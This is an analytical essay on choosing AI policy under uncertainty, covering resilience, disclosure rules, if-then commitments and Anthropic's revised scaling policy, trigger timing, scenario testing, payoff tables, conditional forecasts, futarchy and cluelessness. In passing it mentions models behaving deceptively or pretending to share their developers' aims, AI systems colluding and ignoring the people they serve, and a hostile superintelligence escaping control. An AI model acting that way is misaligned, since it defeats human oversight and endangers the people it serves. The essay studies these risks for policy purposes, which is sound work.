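In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor centre their policy on resilience. By resilience they mean a society's capacity to take a shock, limit the damage and recover. They want governments to prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

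Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is computer security, which they develop in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. When self-spreading programs began to cause billions of dollars of damage on the internet, the successful response was to strengthen the systems under attack, without restricting access to computers. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at distributing fixes. Automated tools that anyone can download have long found flaws on a scale no person can match. These tools have mostly helped defenders, who have better access to the systems they are testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, since for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

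OpenAI's grant programme for cybersecurity is a current example. Kapoor and Narayanan think such efforts are far from enough, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies can't defend themselves. They want governments to pay for testing and repairs there too. In biology, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so a government can screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures also work against attackers who never use AI, so little of the money is wasted if AI turns out to be harmless.

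Brian Jackson of RAND adds an economic argument in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026). He expects AI accidents to become routine and argues that countries should care about the benefits of AI minus the cost of its accidents. Suppose one country gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $40 billion to accidents, while a more careful rival gains $80 billion and loses $10 billion. The rival comes out $10 billion ahead each year. But if the first country started two years earlier, the rival needs 12 years to catch up, so the argument is much weaker if the first few years are decisive. Jackson also says that resilience is worth more as accidents become more severe and spread more easily, but in a mild future it may do little more than protect profit margins.

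Resilience can fail because no one takes on the work it requires. Mengesha points out that society as a whole benefits from resilience, but only a few bear the burden of slowing down or keeping spare capacity, so each of them has a reason to leave the work to others. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience requires the US government to pass laws, allocate money and coordinate many agencies, which it is bad at. A president can more easily restrict a few companies by decree.

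Some of their proposals also don't hold up across different futures, as they acknowledge. Encouraging competition, releasing open models and dividing regulation among several bodies would all help if AI is an ordinary technology, but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously for now and being ready to change course. Changing course would be much harder with open models than with competition policy or the number of regulators, because a government can stop future releases but can't recall models that are already public.

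### Rules that produce information

Governments can also require companies to report accidents, let outsiders test their models and protect employees who raise concerns. Narayanan and Kapoor treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right. They note, for example, that researchers know very little about how criminals and other attackers use AI. The best-known database of AI incidents relies on news reports, so it reflects what journalists find interesting.

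Sarma and colleagues argue that testing for dangerous abilities must come before release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Government testers therefore need access to unreleased models and the skill to assess them.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are a current example of disclosure. In February, Anthropic (2026) committed to publishing one every three to six months, describing what its models can do, how they might cause harm and what protections are in place. It can remove passages for legal, commercial or security reasons. Outside experts review the reports in some circumstances, and since April Anthropic has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, request a review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomes the extra openness but notes that the company still largely reports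 on itself.

If AI is mostly harmless, the main drawback of reporting rules is paperwork. Large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than start-ups, so the rules may protect the companies they were meant to regulate. If AI improves very fast, the reports may be out of date when they appear. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that AI can complete more than triples in six months. Reports also give no protection if a government learns of a danger and does nothing.

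### Commitments that wait for a sign

An if-then commitment is meant to connect the information to an action. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company or regulator states in advance that if a model has a certain ability, it will delay the model until certain protections are in place.

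In his main example, the trigger is a model that can guide a malicious person through making a weapon of mass destruction. He suggests testing whether the model's help would give more than a 10% chance of success to someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A developer of such a model must ensure that even a determined user can't get this help, and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even store it.

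If-then commitments look like the most promising way to set policy without settling the dispute over timelines, because people with opposite expectations can both accept them. Someone who expects the ability next year can expect the protections to take effect then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive agrees to little more than some testing.

It is hard to find out whether a model has reached the trigger. Testing this directly would mean asking novices to build the weapon. Researchers can instead give people laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive, so most tests are sets of questions about chemistry or biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may still be unable to help with the real task, which is much harder. Easy tests therefore become much less informative once models are strong enough to pass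 them.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published policies of this kind by 2024. According to Anthropic, governments have since begun to make such plans compulsory, through California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models have to publish how they will assess and manage catastrophic risks. This is weaker than requiring them to stop at a trigger chosen by a regulator, because the company still writes much of the plan.

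### What happened when models approached a trigger

Anthropic's policy gives the best evidence so far on how triggers work in practice. The first version, from September 2023, required stricter protections for models with more dangerous abilities. In May 2025 the company introduced its next level of protection, including software that blocks dangerous requests and answers about weapons. It says it developed those defences sooner because of the policy, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

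In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development or delay a release when a model's abilities outran its safety measures, Firstpost reports. Critics of AI development had valued this commitment most. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

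Anthropic also gave reasons unrelated to competition. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company applied the stricter protections as a precaution, but its own doubts made it harder to persuade anyone else to act. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would prompt governments to intervene, but they mostly didn't. Finally, no single company can provide some of the protections needed at higher levels on its own, and RAND researchers consider security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

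In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky said he led the work on the new version and took significant responsibility for the change. Critics answered in the comments that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. One said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy to him as binding. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected voluntary policies to work by leading to regulation. His Carnegie paper does say that voluntary commitments alone are unlikely to keep risks low, and it suggests an escape clause for cases where a less careful competitor is about to pull ahead.

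That defence is fair to Karnofsky, but voluntary triggers still have a serious weakness. Companies are most likely to abandon them when several are close to a dangerous ability and each fears losing to the others, which is also when the triggers matter most. GovAI thinks it is better for Anthropic to be honest about this than to make a promise it wouldn't have kept, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps separate sections for what the whole industry should do and what the company itself plans to do.

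Legal force would help with competition, but it wouldn't make the tests clearer. Mengesha cites experiments in which players must jointly pay enough to avert a disaster. When they don't know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among people who understand the stakes and want to cooperate. Cooperation among AI companies could collapse in the same way if a trigger is ambiguous.

People also get used to things that once seemed alarming. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests triggers a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as deceptive behaviour or a model that pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, and nobody paused. These triggers are easy to choose in hindsight, and some may have been poor signs of danger. An organisation should therefore record its reasons for each trigger, because without them nobody can tell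 later whether ignoring it was a sensible correction or a loss of nerve.

### Sorting policies by when they are needed

In RAND's 2026 review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues try to avoid fixed triggers of this kind. (Language models drafted most of the text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) They advise governments to build scenarios from forecasts and prepare for those that are plausible, serious and poorly covered by existing plans. They also ask forecasters to estimate how different government actions would change the outcome, because officials can do little with a probability alone.

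The review's most useful suggestion is to sort policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Expertise within government, the capacity to test models and channels for international cooperation are worth having whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Imposing strict safety requirements now makes sense only if AGI might come soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it comes slowly. For policies that depend on timing, the review ties when to act to the kind of evidence available.

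| Policy area | What should prompt action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | A demonstrated dangerous ability, before release | Tests may be ambiguous or late |
| Research, infrastructure and training specialists | Nothing; governments should continue steadily | Faster AI research may itself add to the danger |
| Help for workers | Observed changes in jobs, wages and productivity | Job losses may come too suddenly |

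The weakness in the second row is my own objection, since the review treats steady support for AI research as sensible whatever the timeline. It may be, but a policy that suits any timeline can still do harm in some futures. If fast progress is dangerous, paying to speed it up makes things worse. The review does acknowledge the problem in the third row, and says governments must set aside money and build retraining schemes and benefit systems years before anyone needs them.

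Sarma and colleagues suggest concrete signs that should make governments revisit a plan based on slow progress, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects without help, or the automation of more than half of AI research. The automation threshold is hard to apply because OpenAI's figure of 46% covers only research tasks of two to four hours, and a different way of counting could put the share of automated research well above or below half.

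The review warns against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests that researchers had meant to last for years, without any dramatic change in policy. The review recommends using such milestones to guide regular reassessment. This is more realistic than expecting a government to act automatically when AI reaches a threshold, but slower, because officials still have to agree on a response after each milestone.

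### Acting before the effects are known

The philosopher of technology David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and habits have formed around it and change is expensive. He concluded that people should prefer choices they can reverse. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by about 100 experts, calls a similar problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for strong evidence may leave people unprotected.

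A policy can become less effective while governments wait for stronger evidence. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares AI to an epidemic. Closing a border works best when there are few cases and little is known about the disease. Once the disease is everywhere, closing the border achieves almost nothing, even though the evidence is excellent by then.

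Laws can be hard to reverse too. Dean Ball, who worked on the US government's AI Action Plan, stresses this in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*. He opposed SB 1047, the Californian safety bill, partly because it would have written a computing power threshold into law, and he says that threshold was out of date before the governor vetoed the bill. He had also said publicly that he would reconsider if models became able to reflect on their answers and correct their mistakes. He did so after OpenAI released a model that could, and a year later he supported SB 53. So stating a trigger in advance can help a person change their mind. One of his readers objected that waiting is politically risky, because AI policy may become so partisan that sensible laws no longer pass.

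Rules that are easy to change can be adapted as AI develops, but they can also be easier to revoke. Kolt and colleagues note that President Biden's 2023 order on AI left agencies a lot of discretion and that President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act is much harder to amend, though officials can update parts of it. The Act doesn't state what evidence would lead officials to make those updates. Kolt and colleagues partly defend this omission because nobody can list every contingency in advance.

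Whether a trigger can fire early enough depends on how fast AI improves and how long the response takes. If an ability doubles every d months and the response takes r months, the trigger has to be set at 1/2^(r/d) of the dangerous level. Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person a working month, or about 167 hours, and that testing the AI, passing a law and installing protections takes 18 months. The trigger should then be set at tasks that take a person about 28 hours if the doubling time is seven months, or about five hours if it is 3.6 months.

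In November 2026, the best public models could complete 27-hour tasks half the time. At the slower pace, the government in this example would be almost exactly at its trigger and have just enough time. At the faster pace, it should have acted more than eight months earlier, and would now have between nine and ten months to finish an 18-month job.

Shortening the response time is usually better than setting triggers very low, which gives more warning but also more false alarms. If the law and the protections were ready and the response took only three months, the trigger could be as high as 94 hours even at the faster pace, and the evidence of danger would be much stronger by then. Much of the value of an if-then commitment may therefore come from making people prepare the response in advance. None of this helps if a company's strongest model improves in secret, or if an ability appears suddenly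 instead of growing steadily.

### Too weak if the danger is real

Someone who thinks the risk is high can accept all the measures described so far and still consider them inadequate, even in combination. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, argues this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become far more capable than any person.

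The paper borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, in which a good password is enough to stop ordinary criminals but nothing a private person does will stop Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. It argues that ordinary defences would help about as little against a hostile superintelligence, and that the only good plan is to avoid creating one. Resilience also assumes that defenders can use AI against attackers. If the AI systems on both sides have their own goals, they might cooperate and ignore the people they are supposed to serve.

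To find such weaknesses, the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone who recommends a policy write a plausible story in which the policy makes things go better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every company and government is acting in its own interest. A policy that depends on a rival passing up an obvious advantage will look doubtful.

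One of its examples is legal liability, which makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In the story, an American company uses an AI system to make its research 50 times faster, but isn't sure that the system shares its aims. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company must choose between carrying on, which may mean losing control of the system, and stopping, which means losing its lead. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects that choice. Retraining schemes fail the test for a different reason. If AI can do all office work, it may soon learn the jobs people are retraining for. The $2 billion scheme from the earlier example would then prevent much less than $10 billion of losses.

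The test also changed the AI Futures Project's own plans. In one of its stories, the United States and China agree to pause, but the writers noticed that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology needed doesn't exist. They revised the story to include an earlier crash programme to develop it, and now treat such research as a priority.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges several limits to testing a policy against a single story. A detailed story feels more likely than it is, and its author may become attached to one future that never comes. A policy can pass the test without being good, and it may fail only because the story is about a different danger from the one the policy addresses. Liability, for example, could do a lot to discourage careless releases that help criminals. A reader adds that political leaders often act on pride or impulse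 rather than in their country's interest. The UK's Government Office for Science reduces the problem of attachment by offering five contrasting scenarios, built from six major uncertainties. It leaves British policy out of all of them so that officials can add a proposal and see what changes.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply, persuasively, that limiting powerful AI to a few organisations is much harder than limiting nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium. The methods for building AI are widely known, and the two estimate that open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Containing AI would require ever stricter controls on research and publishing, and one leak or one cheaper training method could undo them. If restrictions delay the spread of AI by only a few months, a country will still need good defences afterwards.

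If better defences raised every policy's score in the dangerous future of the payoff table by two points, they would be worth having under Proceed, Prepare or Restrict, but the government would still have to choose among the three. If they instead halved the losses in that future, and the other two futures were equally likely, Prepare would beat Proceed only when the chance of danger exceeded 60%, up from 43% without them. Good defences can therefore weaken the case for slowing AI down, but only if they work against the danger in question. It is plausible that they would work against hackers and terrorists, but nobody has shown that they would work against a hostile superintelligence, and the AI Futures Project has good reason to doubt it.

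The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies", and both camps support transparency requirements, incident reports, whistleblower protection and international cooperation. These are good policies to adopt now, but the camps still disagree about other decisions, including the most consequential ones.

### Decisions with no safe option

Pausing the development of stronger AI is the clearest example of a policy whose merits depend on how AI turns out. If AI is manageable, a long pause delays new medicines and other benefits for everyone. If it is dangerous and nobody pauses, the loss may be permanent. A pause by one country or company could also let a less careful rival take the lead. Governments can make a later pause more feasible by developing ways to verify it, which costs little if they never use them. But they will eventually have to choose whether to pause, and preparation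 cannot make both choices acceptable in every future.

Open models present a similar choice. They let outside researchers study AI, give small firms and poorer countries access to it, and prevent a few companies from controlling it, but they also let anyone remove the safeguards. Karnofsky suggests a trigger here too, with developers free to publish weights until a model can help a novice make a weapon of mass destruction. He adds that some dangers may justify better security for closed models but not giving up open ones. A government could also require a delay between testing and publication, to give hospitals and software companies time to fix their weaknesses. If those weaknesses can't be fixed, the delay only postpones the decision about whether to publish.

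The disagreement about open models is partly about who should control AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defending against superintelligence means concentrating control, while preventing people from abusing AI means spreading it out, and they doubt that a compromise would work. The AI Futures Project thinks they exaggerate the conflict. It doesn't want to ban open models while leaving large companies alone, and it expects those companies' models to reach dangerous abilities first. It thinks rules for those companies, or a treaty between the United States and China, could reduce both the risk of losing control of AI and the concentration of power. It also doubts that spreading AI widely makes it easier to respond to a crisis, just as financial sanctions are easier to impose through a few large banks than through thousands of cryptocurrencies.

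That narrows the conflict as long as a few companies own the most dangerous models. Once an open model matches them, a government that restricted only those companies will have to choose between letting everyone have the same abilities and trying to stop such models from being published anywhere.

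## Whether choosing a policy avoids prediction

The main objection to choosing policies without relying on forecasts is that anyone who prefers one policy to another has already predicted something about their effects. A government deciding whether to ban the publication of an open model can decline to guess when AGI will arrive, but it can't avoid having expectations about its own policies. If it bans publication, it presumably thinks the ban will keep the model away from some dangerous people. It would have little reason to impose the ban if it expected a foreign company to publish an equally strong model a month later.

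### Where the predictions are

Most of the predictions in the table for Proceed, Prepare and Restrict are in the payoffs. In the dangerous future, Prepare scores −40 and Proceed scores −60, which assumes that safety research, testing and emergency plans would prevent a third of the harm. The AI Futures Project would expect them to prevent far less if the threat were a hostile superintelligence. Testing the policies in thousands of simulated futures doesn't remove such an assumption if every simulation uses the same model of what each policy does. RAND discovered how much the official estimates for terrorism insurance depended on assumptions about Congress's behaviour only because somebody thought to vary them.

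Choosing which futures to test a policy against is also a prediction, because leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. For example, none of Kalra and Groves's 500 futures for self-driving cars included a public backlash after a crash.

Analysts sometimes leave a future out because they find it too far-fetched. This is a judgement about probability, and it matters most under the rules that are supposed to do without probabilities. If officials omit the dangerous future from the table, maximin favours Proceed, whose worst outcome is then 60. If they include it, maximin favours Restrict, whether the chance of danger is 2% or 90%. The choice of policy therefore depends on whether officials think the danger likely enough to include.

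### Break-even probabilities

People who favour robust policies can accept all this and still reply that choosing often requires much less than a forecast. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016) that a person can judge which of two acts has the higher expected value without estimating the value of either.

Suppose the chance of the dangerous future is p, and the other two futures share the remaining probability equally. In those two futures Proceed scores 60 and 100, an average of 80, so its expected value is 80(1 − p) − 60p. The same calculation for each policy gives:

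- Proceed: 80 − 140p
- Prepare: 65 − 105p
- Restrict: 25 − 35p

Proceed and Prepare are equally good when 15 = 35p, where p is the chance of danger, so they break even at 3/7, or about 43%. Prepare and Restrict break even at 4/7, or about 57%. A government that accepts these payoffs only has to judge where the chance of danger falls relative to these two thresholds. It doesn't need to know whether the chance is 5% or 25%, because Proceed is best at both.

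The equal split between the two safe futures is also an assumption, but officials can check how much it matters. If all the remaining probability goes to slow progress, Proceed and Prepare are equally good when the chance of danger is 33%. If it all goes to fast, manageable progress, they are equally good at 50%. Officials should therefore choose Proceed if they put the chance of danger below a third and reject it if they put the chance above a half, however they divide the rest.

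People who disagree about the payoffs, however, will draw the lines in different places.

| Payoffs in the dangerous future | Proceed is best below | Restrict is best above |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original table | 43% | 57% |
| Every loss ten times larger | 7% | 12% |
| Every loss a hundred times larger | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Original losses, but preparation achieves almost nothing (Prepare scores −58) | 52% | 52% |

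In the last row Prepare is never the best choice, so there is only one threshold. The third row shows when a disagreement about probability starts to affect the choice of policy. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability of extinction was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. If the dangerous future means extinction, both medians are far below 43%, so the two groups could agree on Proceed with the original payoffs. With losses a hundred times larger, the superforecasters should still choose Proceed, but the experts should choose Restrict.

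Break-even probabilities also make the objection about hidden predictions more precise. With the original payoffs, an official who chooses Prepare is acting as if the chance of danger were between 43% and 57%. The official may reply that they chose Prepare because it has the smallest maximum regret, not because of any belief about probability. That is a fair reply if they have no such belief. But an official who privately thinks the chance is about 5% should know that choosing Prepare gives up 13 points of expected value for the sake of caution.

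### Forecasts of what a policy would do

A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2029 could be a reason to restrict AI, to prepare for it or to hurry ahead of a rival, so a minister can't choose a policy from the date alone. A conditional forecast describes what will happen if somebody takes a particular action, so a minister can compare the forecasts for two policies directly.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how the answer would change under various assumptions. These are some of the specialists' medians.

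| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies make safeguards hard to bypass and the law requires suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

Taken at face value, the last two rows mean that the safeguards lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points. An epidemic on this scale kills at least 100,000 people, so the safeguards would prevent at least 850 expected deaths in that year. A health ministry can compare that number with the cost of screening, which it couldn't do with a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

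Most participants wrongly thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. That mistake doesn't affect the specialists' estimate of what safeguards would achieve if AI gained the ability. A conditional forecast can stay useful even when the forecaster gets the timing badly wrong, which is a considerable advantage because so many predictions about when AI will reach a given ability have been wrong.

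It is harder to check, though. Only one version of 2028 will happen, so nobody can score the forecasts for the others.

To help a government choose a policy, a conditional forecast also needs a condition that the government controls. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) collected forecasts of what would happen to the American economy if AI surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks. Such forecasts help a finance ministry prepare for rapid progress, but they don't show what effect any particular tax or training scheme would have.

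The economist Jason Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes using conditional forecasts as triggers for regulation. An agency would build several AI forecasting systems and let them read the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each system would independently estimate the chance of particular disasters, such as a biological one, within periods of one month to a year if a company released its model. Regulators could then act before a test or an accident revealed the danger. To choose the probability at which to act, they would still need a break-even probability, which depends on payoffs. AI forecasters also have no track record of predicting such disasters.

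### Betting on decisions

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that people should bet on the consequences of decisions. Under the form of government he calls "futarchy", voters would choose the goals, and prices in these betting markets would determine which policies are adopted or rejected.

His slides, *Conditional Markets*, use the example of whether moving troops would lead to war. One ticket pays $1 if the troops move, and another pays $1 only if they move and war follows. If traders will swap ten "move and war" tickets for three "move" tickets, they put the chance of war at 30% if the troops move. If the troops stay, both tickets are worthless, so nobody gains or loses by the swap. A similar pair of tickets gives the chance of war if the troops stay, and the government can compare the two prices.

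Governments adopt policies for reasons, and those reasons may also affect the outcome. The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, gives the example of bets on whether there will be a nuclear war if President Trump declares a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger of the no-fly zone itself, but they would also take the declaration as a sign that Trump was in an aggressive mood and might do other dangerous things. The price would reflect both, while someone deciding whether to declare the no-fly zone needs to know only its own effect.

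An invented example shows how misleading this could be for AI. Suppose a government has a 50% chance of receiving secret evidence of danger. If it does, the chance of a catastrophe is 10% without restrictions and 6% with them. If it doesn't, the chances are 1% and 0.6%. Restrictions therefore cut the risk by 40% either way. But suppose the government imposes them 90% of the time when it has the evidence and 10% when it doesn't. The chance of a catastrophe given restrictions is then 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 0.6%, or about 5.5%. Without restrictions it is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1%, or 1.9%. Even traders who understood all this would set prices that made restrictions look almost three times as dangerous as having none.

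Letting a market make the decision doesn't guarantee the better choice. Dynomight imagines a market that chooses which of two coins to flip. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (a 59% chance) or always lands tails (a 41% chance). People bet on heads for each coin, and the organiser flips the one with the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but a bet on B is worth more, because if B turns out to be the tails coin before the market closes, its price will collapse and the bettors will get their money back.

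Somebody ran this as a real experiment and revealed the truth about coin B 24 hours before the market closed. Until then, traders had priced B well above A, as Dynomight had predicted. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that such prices are badly biased but says the cause is avoidable. The bias arises when the decision follows from information that comes out after traders set the price. He suggests announcing the decision time just beforehand and letting people with inside information trade. If the timing is uncertain, the organiser can hold a fresh market before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. Making some decisions at random would also work.

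Hanson's remedies suit a company board better than a government dealing with dangerous AI. Officials could hardly trade on classified evidence, and a parliament is unlikely to decide at random whether to ban a model. A government can at least ask forecasters to imagine that it adopted the policy for reasons unrelated to the danger, though nobody could score their answers. Dynomight doesn't want to abandon conditional markets either, and suggests treating their prices as sceptically as the finding that people with high vitamin D levels are less likely to die in a given year. Those people also tend to be richer and thinner, so the vitamin may not be the cause.

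### When nobody can foresee the long run

A more radical worry applies to robust policies as much as to forecasts. Most of an action's consequences lie in the distant future, and nobody can foresee them. If these distant consequences matter as much as nearer ones, it is unclear how anyone can judge one policy better than another.

Greaves begins with the example of someone helping an old lady across the road. This delays other pedestrians by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and eventually which children are conceived. Those children's lives will have far larger effects than the help itself, and there is no reason to expect those effects to cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, their total will typically be about 100 times the size of one effect.

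Greaves thinks this kind of ignorance is harmless. For every story in which helping the lady leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. These possibilities cancel out, so the foreseeable benefit determines which choice has the higher expected value.

She is much less confident about cases where people have specific reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Giving away bed nets saves children from malaria, but it may also change the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments that this would be good and that it would be bad. Those arguments aren't mirror images of one another, so nobody can simply cancel them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness and says it also affects large government decisions, such as whether to go to war. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to her, argues that the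 line between the harmless and the troubling cases doesn't hold, which would make the problem worse.)

AI policy fits her description well. Restricting AI may prevent a disaster, or it may let a less careful country take the lead. Safety research may make AI easier to control, but it may also speed up AI's spread by making it more useful.

Greaves considers what people in this position should do if they use a range of probabilities. If the chance of danger ranges from 10% to 50%, Proceed is best at 10% and Prepare is best at 50%. A liberal rule permits both, a strict rule permits neither, and on the view she finds most promising, there is no definite answer about which is permissible. A government could not use any of these views to choose between the two policies.

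Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that people can't even conceive of many of the futures that matter, and understand others too vaguely to evaluate them. If so, the payoff table is missing some columns. Suppose the chance of danger is 20%, so Proceed leads Prepare by 52 to 44. If 10% of the total probability goes to futures nobody has thought of, Proceed's lead from the known futures shrinks to 7.2 points, and it disappears if Prepare is on average 72 points better in the unknown ones. Nobody can say whether Prepare is 72 points better in those futures, 72 points worse or neither.

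DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary also titled *Cluelessness*, divides the argument into three claims:

- To prefer an action because of its total consequences, people need reason to think that an ideally informed and rational version of themselves would give it the higher expected value.
- If they understand the consequences too vaguely, they have no such reason.
- Their understanding of the total consequences of any action, for everyone and for all time, is that vague.

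He concludes that concern for all those consequences can't justify preferring any action to any other, including work to prevent an AI catastrophe.

DiGiovanni disputes that unknown benefits and harms should cancel out here as they did for the old lady. He argues that a newly discovered consequence would give people reason to revise their beliefs about those still undiscovered, and then the balance would no longer be exact. He also points out that altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good plan look bad.

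In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) rejects the argument because he is less confident that DiGiovanni's three claims are all true than that starting a nuclear war would be worse than not starting one. He accepts that many questions are extremely hard, but thinks it goes much too far to conclude that no amount of investigation could justify an answer. He also proposes that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good long-run effects. A commenter imagined an "Anti-Richard", whose best guess is that a nuclear war would prevent extinction by making the survivors more peaceful, and asked why anyone should trust one guess over the other. Chappell replied that people have to examine the two arguments and judge for themselves. He is probably right that every belief eventually rests on such judgement, but his reply helps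 little with AI policy, where sensible people make opposite judgements.

Other replies try to get some guidance from a range of probabilities. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Results: cluelessness critiques competition* describes the best of 76 essays submitted in 2026. The winner proposed first ruling out options that aren't best at any probability in the range. If the range is 10% to 50%, this rules out Restrict. The second step is to pick an option that is uniquely best for at least one probability in the range. A judge objected that such an option might be terrible at the other probabilities.

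Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed degrees of preference instead of a yes or no. One of his formulas takes the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges of expected value and divides it by the sum of half the width of each range. For a 10% to 50% chance of danger, the expected value of Proceed ranges from 10 to 66 and that of Prepare from 12.5 to 54.5. Their midpoints are 38 and 33.5, so the score is 4.5 ÷ (28 + 21), or about 0.09 in favour of Proceed. This very weak preference seems a fair description of the evidence in the table. The score still depends on the limits of the range, which one of the judges thought were hopelessly vague in practice. None of the three judges, who included DiGiovanni, significantly changed their minds.

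### Decisions with nearer aims

DiGiovanni limits his conclusion to people who want to count all consequences, or at least very distant ones. Rules against lying, or compassion for someone nearby, can still guide them. He also accepts that people can trust their judgement when they understand how an action works and have repeatedly succeeded in similar cases. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, another essay from the competition, objects that it is unclear where understanding becomes too vague to trust. But people clearly understand some decisions well enough to trust their judgement. Greaves observes that ordinary choices, such as whether to give up caffeine, have the same structure as her troubling cases, and most people make them without much distress.

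Governments mostly have nearer-term aims. A health ministry wants to prevent epidemics in the next ten or twenty years, and it knows how screening DNA orders would make a pathogen harder to obtain. Screening may have strange effects on the twenty-third century, but the ministry isn't trying to control those. The worry about distant effects does affect arguments for AI policy that rely on the enormous number of people who might live if humanity survives, because nearly all the value they count lies in the distant future. A government can care about extinction without relying on those arguments, because extinction would kill everyone now alive.

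Some AI decisions are hard even when the aims are nearer. No government has controlled AI that is far more capable than people, and nobody understands well how it would behave. A minister who cares only about the next twenty years may still not know whether permitting such a system would make those years better.

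## When a forecast is worth making

A minister who doesn't know whether to permit a powerful AI system can ask for a forecast. Getting one takes time and money, and it will help only if at least one possible answer would change the minister's choice. The value of information is how much better the minister can expect the decision to turn out with the information than without it. Analysts can calculate this value before they know the answer, so it can help them choose which forecasts to pay for.

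### Which questions are worth asking

Suppose the three futures in the payoff table for Proceed, Prepare and Restrict are equally likely. With no further information, the government should choose Proceed, which has the best average score, 33.3.

If the government could learn which future was coming, it would choose Proceed for slow progress (60 points) or fast and manageable progress (100), and Restrict for fast and dangerous progress (−10). Each future has a one-in-three chance, so before learning the answer the government can expect (60 + 100 − 10)/3 = 50 points. That is 16.7 points more than it can expect without the information, and no forecast about these futures can be worth more than that.

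Now suppose the government can learn only whether progress will be slow or fast. If it is slow, Proceed is best and scores 60. If it is fast, AI is equally likely to be manageable or dangerous, so Proceed averages (100 − 60)/2 = 20, Prepare also averages 20, and Restrict averages 5. No option beats Proceed in either case, and the government would have chosen Proceed anyway. Its expected score is still (60 + 20 + 20)/3 = 33.3, so the information is worth nothing.

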